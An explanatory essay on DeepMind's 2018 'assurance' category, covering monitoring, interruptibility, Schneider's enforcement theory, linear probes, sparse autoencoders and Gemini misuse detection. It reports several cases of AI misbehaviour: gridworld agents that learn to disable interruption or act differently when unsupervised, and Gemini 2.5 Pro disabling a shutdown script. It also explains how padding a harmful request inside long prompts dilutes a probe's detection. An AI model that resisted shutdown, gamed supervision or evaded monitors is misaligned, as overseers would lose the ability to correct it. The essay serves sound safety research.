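# Assurance in DeepMind's 2018 account of AI safety: monitoring and enforcement

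## DeepMind's 2018 division of AI safety and its third category

Technical AI safety is research into keeping an AI system's behaviour close to what its designers intended. On 27 September 2018, the safety team at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, opened a blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The post sorted the field's problems into three categories: specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns the goal people give a system, and robustness concerns how the system copes with unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Assurance concerns whether the people in charge of a running system can understand what it is doing and can correct or stop it.

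Vika (2018) announced the post on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The team expected its later posts to broadly fit the same outline, but also expected its views to change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three names to introduce the field. The description of the post below is based on contemporary reports.

### What each category covered

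Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* illustrates specification with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. The article reports three levels of specification, or descriptions of what a system is for. The ideal specification is what people wish for, the design specification is the blueprint they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the system's resulting behaviour. A specification problem is a gap between the wishes and the behaviour.

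Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, illustrated the division with a robotic vacuum cleaner. If its designers reward it for each bit of dirt it collects, it might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In DeepMind's terms, the ideal specification is a clean floor, the design specification is a count of dirt collected, and the revealed specification is a machine that repeatedly collects dirt it has spilled. The vacuum does very well by the measure its designers gave it, so it has not malfunctioned.

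To illustrate robustness, Ecoffet and colleagues described the same vacuum breaking a vase, an object missing from its training data, because it does not understand that vases are fragile. Analytics India Magazine listed three problems of this kind from the post: distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of training; adversarial inputs, which someone has crafted to make the system fail; and unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while trying things out in order to learn. Designers can work on preventing such failures or on recovery, so that the system steadies itself or degrades gracefully when one happens.

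Ecoffet and colleagues described assurance problems as problems of understanding a system and keeping control of it. They concern whether a person can interpret the rule by which the agent acts, and whether a person can turn the agent off easily and safely if something goes wrong. The vacuum's owner, for example, would like to know what it will do about the vase before it reaches the shelf, and would like a way to stop it on the way there. These questions are separate from whether the vacuum's goal is right or its training adequate. A vacuum could have the right goal and handle vases perfectly, yet still be impossible to interpret and have no off switch.

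The post split assurance into monitoring and enforcement. According to Analytics India Magazine, monitoring means inspecting a system to analyse and predict what it does, and enforcement means designing mechanisms to control or restrict what it does. The magazine placed interpretability under monitoring and interruptibility under enforcement.

Interpretability usually means methods for making a model's workings understandable to people, but the magazine defined it more loosely, as well-designed measurement tools and protocols that let people assess the quality of a system's decisions. People can assess that quality without looking inside the system, so monitoring, under this reported definition, also includes behavioural inspection, which is learning about a system from what it does.

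The simplest enforcement mechanism is an off-switch, which lets a person halt a system, but interruptibility requires more. Two years before the post, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a method they called safe interruptibility. According to a University of Oxford announcement, the method lets people or automatic overseers interrupt an agent repeatedly without the agent learning about the interruptions or taking steps to avoid or manipulate them. The researchers envisioned using it to take control of a misbehaving robot, get it out of a delicate situation, or even borrow it for a task it had never learned.

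The related terms "interruptibility" and "corrigibility" are easily confused. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, used "interruptibility" for an operator's ability to intervene and halt a system, and "corrigibility" for the ability to modify the system or update its goals. The paper also considered whether a system cooperates with such interventions when they conflict with its goals, and most writers now use "corrigibility" for that disposition to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* later defined interruptibility more broadly, for AI agents that carry out multi-step plans, as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with.

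"Assurance" had an older meaning in safety engineering, justified confidence that a system will perform as expected. Wang and Englander adopted that definition for Johns Hopkins University's Institute for Assured Autonomy in *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise started from the principles of classical assurance for risky computer-based systems and asked how they apply to AI. DeepMind's category was instead about the ability to understand and control a system, which is possible without such confidence. An operator may have a reliable off-switch for a system in which nobody has much confidence. Engineers may also have excellent grounds for trusting a device that nobody can stop halfway, such as an airbag. Not all later classifications kept DeepMind's meaning.

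### Agents, policies and trained networks

DeepMind's safety work in this period mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards and punishments which actions to take. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the agent and its world as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of its world, s, and takes an action, a. The world then moves to a new state, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a number, R(s, a), given by the reward function R. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode.

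Each world is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, and the agent can move left, right, up or down. It loses one point per step, and in worlds with a goal cell, reaching that cell earns 50 points and ends the episode. With no other rewards, a ten-step route earns 40 points in total and a fourteen-step route earns 36, so training favours the shorter one. If the agent never reaches the goal, the episode ends after 100 steps with a score of −100. The reward function, R, sets these points but doesn't include the reasons for them. If the shorter route does damage that R leaves out, training will still favour that route.

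A policy that does well in training can do badly in deployment. In one of the grids, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on one version of the lake. They then tested the trained agents on versions with the bridge shifted by one cell. The average scores were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and some bumped into the same wall for an entire episode.

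Ideally, one could inspect such an agent beforehand and see that it had learned "go to this cell" instead of the "find the bridge" its designers hoped for. This is difficult because of how the agent stores what it has learned. Both algorithms use a neural network, which Wang and Englander describe as a web of connected nodes, each with a set of numerical weights. A node takes in numbers, applies a function that uses its weights, and passes a value to the next nodes. During training, an objective function scores the whole network's output, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust all the weights slightly. Repeating this, possibly millions of times, produces a rule that no programmer wrote down.

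By comparison, linear regression in its simplest form fits a straight line to data. The fitted model consists of a slope and a starting point, and anyone can read off what it predicts and why. The networks in the gridworld experiments were tiny for the field, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each. Even so, every node in the first layer feeds every node in the second, which makes 10,000 weights between those layers alone, for a world of at most a hundred cells. The largest networks that Wang and Englander had in mind had billions of parameters. Anyone can inspect these numbers, but no single one means "avoid lava", and the behaviour comes from all of them acting together. Researchers call such a model a black box for this reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has described the technology as "more akin to something grown than something made", according to The Decoder.

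### The gap in the earlier lists

The idea that people need control over a running system predates the 2018 post. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divided research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. Verification concerns whether a system provably has certain formal properties, validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements still behaves badly, and security concerns deliberate manipulation. Control means human control after a system begins to operate, which the paper expressed as the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" This is close to enforcement. Understanding what the system is doing was not a separate area.

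*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 DeepMind paper that Ortega co-wrote, presented eight small environments, each built around one safety problem. It sorted the problems into only two categories, specification and robustness. Each environment had a reward function, which the agent received, and a performance function, which was hidden from the agent and measured what the designers wanted. The paper classed a problem as one of robustness if the two functions were the same and as one of specification if they differed.

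The test allows only two kinds of problem, because the reward function and the performance function either match or do not. It classes interruptibility as a specification problem because the reward function in that environment favours an agent that disables its own interruption mechanism, and the performance function does not.

Leike and colleagues left interpretability out of their gridworlds, along with formal verification and several other problems. They wrote that it was harder to express as a gridworld, but that they did not think it unimportant. The difficulty does not seem to come only from the choice of grids. A performance function scores what an agent does, but whether a person understands the agent also depends on the person. Two agents that make identical moves get identical scores, even if one is transparent and the other opaque.

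Another environment in the suite has a short route to the goal across a yellow tile and a long route around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for stepping on the tile. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time. Both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was present and to cut across the tile when the supervisor was absent. The paper compares this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

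The experimenters could see this because they had built the environment and could remove the supervisor. A tester who did not know which feature of the situation the policy depends on might happen to run only trials that include a supervisor. The agent would take the long way round in every trial, and more trials of the same kind would reveal nothing new. Examining how the network uses the supervisor signal might settle the matter, provided someone could interpret the network.

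The paper ended by noting that a test suite can show that a problem is present but cannot prove that it is absent. It said that researchers would have to add other techniques to testing to justify more trust in learned systems, and it named interpretability and formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Neither yet existed for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. So at the end of 2017, DeepMind's safety researchers had a two-part scheme and had stated a need that fitted neither part.

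In May 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* compared nine research agendas and found seven recurring clusters of problems. It still treated intelligibility and corrigibility as separate clusters. The first was about how to build agents whose decisions people can understand, and the review connected the second to DeepMind's work on safe interruptibility. Its entry for DeepMind's agenda listed only the eight gridworld problems, though it noted that the laboratory was also working on intelligibility. Four months later, Ortega and Maini's post moved interruptibility from specification, and interpretability from the list of omissions, into assurance.

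## Why understanding and correction were put together

Interpretability researchers and interruptibility researchers share few methods, so the case for putting both subjects in one category has to rest on how an operator would use their results. The following is a reconstruction of that case, not Ortega and Maini's own wording:

1. Designers cannot foresee every way in which a system will fail.
2. Some failures will therefore appear only when the system is in operation.
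3. To limit the harm, an operator has to notice such a failure and be able to act on it.
4. Noticing prevents nothing if the operator cannot act, and the ability to act prevents nothing if the operator does not notice.

If all four hold, protection against unforeseen failures takes both monitoring and enforcement.

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that designers cannot foresee everything. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many of the worst recent accidents, including Three Mile Island, at least partly to components that worked as required but interacted in ways nobody anticipated. Testing doesn't make up for this lack of foresight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and its engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Commercial aircraft have to keep critical failures to about one in a billion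 hours. Showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by understanding their designs in detail, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned systems at present. A mathematical proof that a system could never misbehave would remove the need for an operator to catch anything. Bloomfield and Rushby mention proposals for such proofs for AI but call them speculative.

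Training has a similar limit. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety methods for language models that plan and use tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that safety training can make unsafe behaviour rarer but cannot anticipate all the conditions of deployment. They therefore rely on checks during operation to catch the unsafe behaviour that remains. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Defense Department, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a system's performance can also change after release because of updates, further learning or new surroundings.

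Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defends the claim that an operator needs to both notice and act, calling the powers of review and intervention "inseparable". In one of his examples, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel without knowing why the car is doing this. But Herrmann thinks she should know whether, say, a camera is dirty or the software has misread a good picture, because she would then know where an intervention would help.

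A crash in March 2018, six months before DeepMind's post, shows that noticing a hazard involves predicting where it will go as well as detecting it. An Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The classification then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the tracking software never established where she was heading.

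An organisation can also have a way to stop an AI system but no settled basis for using it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use certain systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

The fourth premise is too strong, because some restrictions work without anyone noticing anything. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track instead of sharing a road. The track keeps the bus away from pedestrians whether or not anyone is watching. Understanding is also useful without an off-switch, since engineers who find a dangerous flaw before release can retrain the system or decide not to release it. The premise holds in the narrower case where a system fails in operation and the right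 response depends on recognising the failure.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The operator tries to stop every flagged action, and the stop works 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two halves combine:

harms prevented = harmful actions × detection rate × stopping rate = 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2

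The monitor also flags 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 harmless actions. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Situation | Harms prevented | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 7.2 | 19.8 |
| The monitor catches every harmful action | 9.0 | 19.8 |
| The stop always works | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| The monitor flags nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The stop never works | 0 | 19.8 |

The share of harms prevented is the detection rate multiplied by the rate at which the stop works, so the value of improving one depends on the other. For every ten potential harms, raising detection by ten percentage points prevents 0.9 more if the stop works 90% of the time, but only 0.1 more if it works 10% of the time. A laboratory that spent its whole budget on monitoring could detect many harms and be unable to prevent them.

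The multiplication assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail on flagged actions than on others. The assumption matters little in this example because the stop would fail on only one of the ten harmful actions. The operator prevents seven harms if that action is among the eight the monitor flags, and eight if it is among the two the monitor misses.

The false alarms matter more. The monitor raises 27.8 alarms on average and only 8 are genuine, so an operator who investigates one will usually find nothing wrong. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one alarm in 26 would be genuine. Herrmann describes a similar problem with software that predicts when industrial equipment will break. When a plant first introduces such a system, it often raises so many false alarms that staff would make many unnecessary repairs if they took them all seriously. If the operator in the example began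 ignoring half the alarms, the harms prevented would fall from 7.2 to 3.6, even with the same monitor and stop.

Without a monitor, prevention falls to zero only if the operator waits for an alarm. An operator who tried to stop all 1,000 actions would prevent nine harms but also stop 891 harmless actions. Stopping 28 actions at random would prevent about a quarter of one harm on average.

Some systems need a third factor, the ability to find which process is responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, lists the ability to "detect, localize, and interrupt" dangerous processes. Localizing may be hard when many processes run at once. If the operator in the example picked out the right process three times in four, the number of harms prevented would drop to 5.4.

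### Two tools and one research problem

The example shows that an operator needs both tools, but they could still be separate research problems. A building's fire protection fails if either its smoke detectors or its sprinklers fail, yet the people who improve sensors have little to learn from the people who design pipes. The arithmetic is a reason to fund both kinds of work, not to expect progress on one to help with the other.

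The best argument for putting monitoring and enforcement together is that the standard for good monitoring depends on the available means of stopping the system, and vice versa. A warning has to arrive early enough for the operator to use it, and the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive each stop is. Herrmann favours interventions that let a process resume afterwards, as when a driver pauses automatic parking until a group of small children has passed. An operator can tolerate many mistaken pauses of that kind, but few mistaken shutdowns of a power station.

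Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same dependence in self-driving cars with a separate emergency-braking system. If the emergency system triggers too easily, the main driving software has to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but might set it off. Engineers therefore have to design the two systems together.

This reply works for the engineer who assembles a complete system. It is weaker for research, because someone can study how a network represents a pedestrian without deciding how the brakes should work. The case for one category would be stronger if a single theory covered both monitoring and enforcement, as one in computer security does for ordinary programs.

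### Schneider's result on enforceable policies

Schneider's theory of enforceable security policies clarifies what monitoring and enforcement can do together, though there is no sign that DeepMind's category drew on it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms, such as firewalls, that watch a program run step by step and terminate it if the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can use only the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, not later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

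Schneider proved that a mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, no continuation can put that right. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
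- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps, so that there is a point at which to intervene.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Enforcing the rule requires only information about what the program has already done, which the enforcement mechanism can track with just two states, "no file read" and "file read". The mechanism starts in the first state and switches to the second when the program reads a file. After that, it terminates the program at any attempt to send a message.

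Watching a single run of a program cannot show whether someone could work out a secret from its output, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. It also cannot reveal a broken promise that no user will wait forever, because any wait, however long, might still end.

The mechanism can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. For example, a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds is a safety property, but the mechanism cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the mechanism can enforce it by halting the program.

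*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A rule that blocks logins for a few time units after a failed attempt is enforceable, because the mechanism can observe the failure and prevent the next login. A rule that the system must deliver an item within three time units of a request is not enforceable, because the mechanism can observe time passing but can't stop it.

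Basin and colleagues also stated explicitly that the mechanism must prevent every run that breaks the policy and must not terminate any run that complies. The invented monitor and stop fail both requirements, since they let 2.8 harms through and raise 19.8 false alarms. Without the second requirement, enforcement would be trivial, because an operator could satisfy any safety property by preventing the program from doing anything.

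The theory shows why DeepMind's gridworld with a supervisor was difficult. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that behaves the same whether or not the supervisor is present. Checking that rule requires comparing two runs, so no mechanism that only watches execution can enforce it exactly. The designers could instead enforce the stricter rule "never step on the yellow tile", which can be checked in a single run. According to Schneider, mechanisms that claim to prevent information leaks also enforce a different policy that is strict enough to rule out leaks.

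Schneider deliberately excluded tools that analyse a program's code to work out all its possible runs. He expected this information to make enforcement more powerful but left open how much. Interpretability might eventually supply similar information about a neural network, such as how its behaviour would change if the supervisor left. Understanding a system could therefore change which rules people can enforce on it, which is a better reason for pairing understanding with correction than the fact that operators need both tools.

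However, this support is limited. Schneider's mechanism needs an exact rule, and even "no sending after reading a file" requires someone to identify every way the program can send a message. He warned that some of these may be buried deep inside the program. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI agent can cause harm. The theory also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism and that the mechanism can terminate the program. Research on interruptibility starts from the worry that a learning agent may come to violate those assumptions.

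### A category defined by timing

Specification and robustness each refer to a kind of failure. Most accounts describe assurance as covering the period when the system is running, so one incident can fall under both assurance and another category. If a vacuum cleaner punctures its own bag, its behaviour is a specification failure, and an owner who notices and unplugs it is practising assurance.

The earlier category of control, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, was also defined by timing.

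Descriptions of assurance differed on when it takes place. In 2019 the machine-learning conference ICLR held a workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, that used DeepMind's three categories. In the workshop's description, assurance covers a system's activity "before and during its operation", and interpretability is used before large-scale deployment to determine whether a system is well specified and robust. This makes interpretability partly a check on the other two categories. The workshop also put privacy under assurance, including the question of how to keep a trained system from revealing personal information in its training data. Privacy has little to do with noticing a failure and stopping it, so its inclusion suggests that people had begun to use the category for topics that fitted nowhere else.

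One defence of the scheme is that specification and robustness describe properties people want a system to have, while assurance describes what people can do if it lacks them. A research programme that listed only the properties would have no plan for its own mistakes. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. Bloomfield and Rushby separate avoiding faults, tolerating them before they cause a failure, and managing a failure once it has happened. But they classify all three strategies by where in the chain of events the protection acts, whereas DeepMind's scheme defines two categories by the properties people want and the third by what people can do. The scheme works well as a checklist, but it can't sort every problem into exactly one category.

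### The reclassification of interruptibility

In November 2017, ten months before the post, DeepMind's safety researchers classed safe interruptibility as a specification problem. Their environment for it is a small warehouse with a narrow corridor between the agent and its goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then has to stay there for the rest of the episode, losing a point per step. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer route.

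Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the route past the button takes fourteen. An agent that goes straight ahead earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, averaging −30. An agent that presses the button first always earns 36. The reward function therefore favours disabling the interruption. The designers' hidden performance function counts only episodes without an interruption. By that measure the direct route scores 40 and the detour 36, so the agent should leave the button alone. This mismatch between the two functions is why the problem was classified under specification.

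This incentive had not changed by the time interruptibility became part of assurance. The ICLR workshop description still explained that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they lead to less reward. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-written the gridworlds paper, was one of the workshop's organisers, and she wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that it aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. A critic could reasonably conclude that the researchers had reclassified the problem without changing it.

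A problem can be caused by a fault in one category but matter because of its effects in another, which answers the critic. A loose wire in a fire alarm is an electrical fault, but it matters because of fires. Similarly, a badly chosen reward can teach an agent to disable its off-switch. This matters more than most reward errors because the operator can then no longer correct all the others. The 2017 scheme also had only two categories, so the earlier choice is weak evidence that the researchers saw no connection with oversight.

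The answer justifies the move but weakens the case for pairing understanding with correction. The remedies for the warehouse agent are changes to its reward or to the way it learns, since Orseau and Armstrong had shown that interruptions affect some learning rules and not others. Researchers who look for such remedies do much the same work as other specification researchers, and they don't need to interpret a network to do it.

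### Assurance as justified confidence

Safety engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, so they would not count a monitor and a stop as assurance by themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the claim that needs justifying, for example that harmful behaviour occurs no more than once in a million demands. Engineers justify their confidence with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected, and the 2026 edition keeps that definition.

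The worked example has some assurance in DeepMind's sense, because an operator can often see a harmful action coming and can usually stop it. But an engineer would ask how anyone knows that the detection rate is 80% and the stopping rate 90%, and whether those rates will hold next year. Even if they do, 2.8 harmful actions get through in every 1,000 actions, while Bloomfield and Rushby associate even weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in 1,000.

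Prior evidence about a design can make such claims much easier to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of operation without a failure can support a prediction of another 10n failure-free hours. Without that prior confidence, the same record supports only an even chance of another n hours without a failure. This is one reason engineers want to understand a system before it runs, and it gives interpretability a possible role separate from helping people switch a system off in time.

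The two senses overlap in practice, because engineers also use monitors and stops. When they can't establish in advance that a component is safe, they may add a guard, a separate part that checks the component's behaviour during operation and intervenes if a check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this for many systems that contain AI. For example, an AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI if the drone strays. Together they do what DeepMind called monitoring and enforcement.

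The engineers then have to justify confidence in the guard as well, with separate evidence for its checks and its remedies, since both add complexity and can introduce new hazards. This is feasible for the drone because its guard contains no AI. It is harder for a self-driving car, whose guard has to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. If the guard uses machine learning to do so, engineers have the same trouble justifying confidence in it as in the car. Engineers can justify more confidence in a guard that relies on simpler sensors and emergency braking, but it will miss some dangers and brake abruptly for others.

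## Interpretability: monitoring a model from the inside

Researchers use interpretability methods to explain a single decision, to find the mechanism behind a behaviour (the computation inside the network that produces it whenever it occurs), or to detect a property while the model is running. The owner of the robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, might ask why it swerved at the shelf yesterday, how its network recognises fragile objects, or whether it is about to hit a vase.

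Only detection gives operators the kind of monitoring they need. People usually look for an explanation after the damage is done, and understanding a mechanism doesn't help warn anyone until someone uses it to build a detector. Still, much of the field's ambition has gone into work on mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) expect this work to bring "greater assurance" about how AI systems behave.

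Most of this research now concerns language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each layer of the network, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text so far.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build a simple one, researchers collect prompts and label each as having the property or not. They run the prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. If a prompt has n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes:

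x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

s = w·x̄ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The first line averages the activations. The second multiplies each number in the average by a weight, then sums the results and a constant, b, to get the score, s. The third turns s into a probability, p, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights, w, and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for prompts with the property and −log(1 − p) for the rest, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The operator then picks a threshold and flags every prompt whose p exceeds it.

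Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with an average activation of (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. A prompt at (0.2, 0.6) would score −1.2, which gives p = 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first and pass the second.

The probe leaves the model unchanged and takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the property. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that was only correlated with the property in the training data.

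### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove this limit by breaking activations down into recognisable concepts without any labels. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the method as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of activations. In its basic form, it takes an activation x and computes:

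f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the matching f is the strength with which that feature is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The second line adds the active features together, plus a constant a, to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts W, c, a and the features to minimise:

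‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how badly the reconstruction misses. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most of the f values to zero.

For example, an autoencoder with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can use the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone at strength 5. The penalty favours the single feature because the total strength is 5 rather than 7.

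The penalty also distorts the feature strengths. With λ = 0.2, the total is lowest when the third feature's strength is 4.9 instead of 5, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their variant to reduce biases of this kind, and some later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their strength.

Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that activates on question marks is easy to name, but many others are not. If the features matched the concepts the model uses, an operator could monitor the few that mattered and know which concept had triggered an alarm.

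### Google DeepMind's tests in 2025

Low reconstruction error does not show that the features are useful, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a monitoring task. They used the features to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, with a linear probe as the baseline.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also added harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as questions about how many words were in a dangerous request. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, from different collections and with different jailbreaks, to measure how well each method worked on unfamiliar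 prompts.

The linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts than the detectors built from autoencoder features. It scored 0.999, which means it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do best, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

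Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. For the original autoencoder, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder evidently discarded information that the probe needed.

The features did help to expose a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also expose faults in a dataset. They recounted in *Takeaways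 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early gains from autoencoders in their own experiments kept disappearing once they tried harder to find a strong baseline.

These results don't show whether the features are real. Harmful intent may be too vague to consist of a few basic concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the right ones. The task also had plenty of labelled examples, so a probe should do well on it. But an operator who wants to detect a known danger has little reason to prefer the autoencoder over a probe.

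### The pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues said that their own results were not enough to make them change direction. But other groups had reported disappointing results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or alter their behaviour, and the team gave basic autoencoder research a lower priority in light of all these results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes".

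In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the change to the team's whole programme. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and now thought this had been a mistake, because nobody knew how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The post recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

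The simplest method may be to read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

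The team still released autoencoders for other researchers while giving its own research on them a lower priority. This is consistent with its view that the method is better for discovering unexpected things than for detecting known ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented a collection of autoencoders covering every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard versions have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, with roughly 10 to 150 active on a token, and some versions have up to a million features. The collection also includes transcoders, related tools that help researchers trace a computation from one step to the next.

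### Probes in Gemini

Google now uses probes to help protect Gemini from misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The experiments tested whether probes could detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to identify because a student's question about a famous breach can look much like an attacker's.

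The alternative to probes is to have a language model check every prompt, which can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. The best probes had similar overall error rates at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Simple linear probes were not enough to achieve this, mainly because of long prompts.

Gemini can read about a million tokens at once, so an attacker can hide a short request in a huge amount of ordinary code. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 4 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt when the average is above zero. If 20 of a prompt's 50 tokens belong to a harmful request, the average is 1 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 20 tokens are among 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them.

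Judging a prompt by its single highest-scoring token avoids the dilution but can cause false alarms, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

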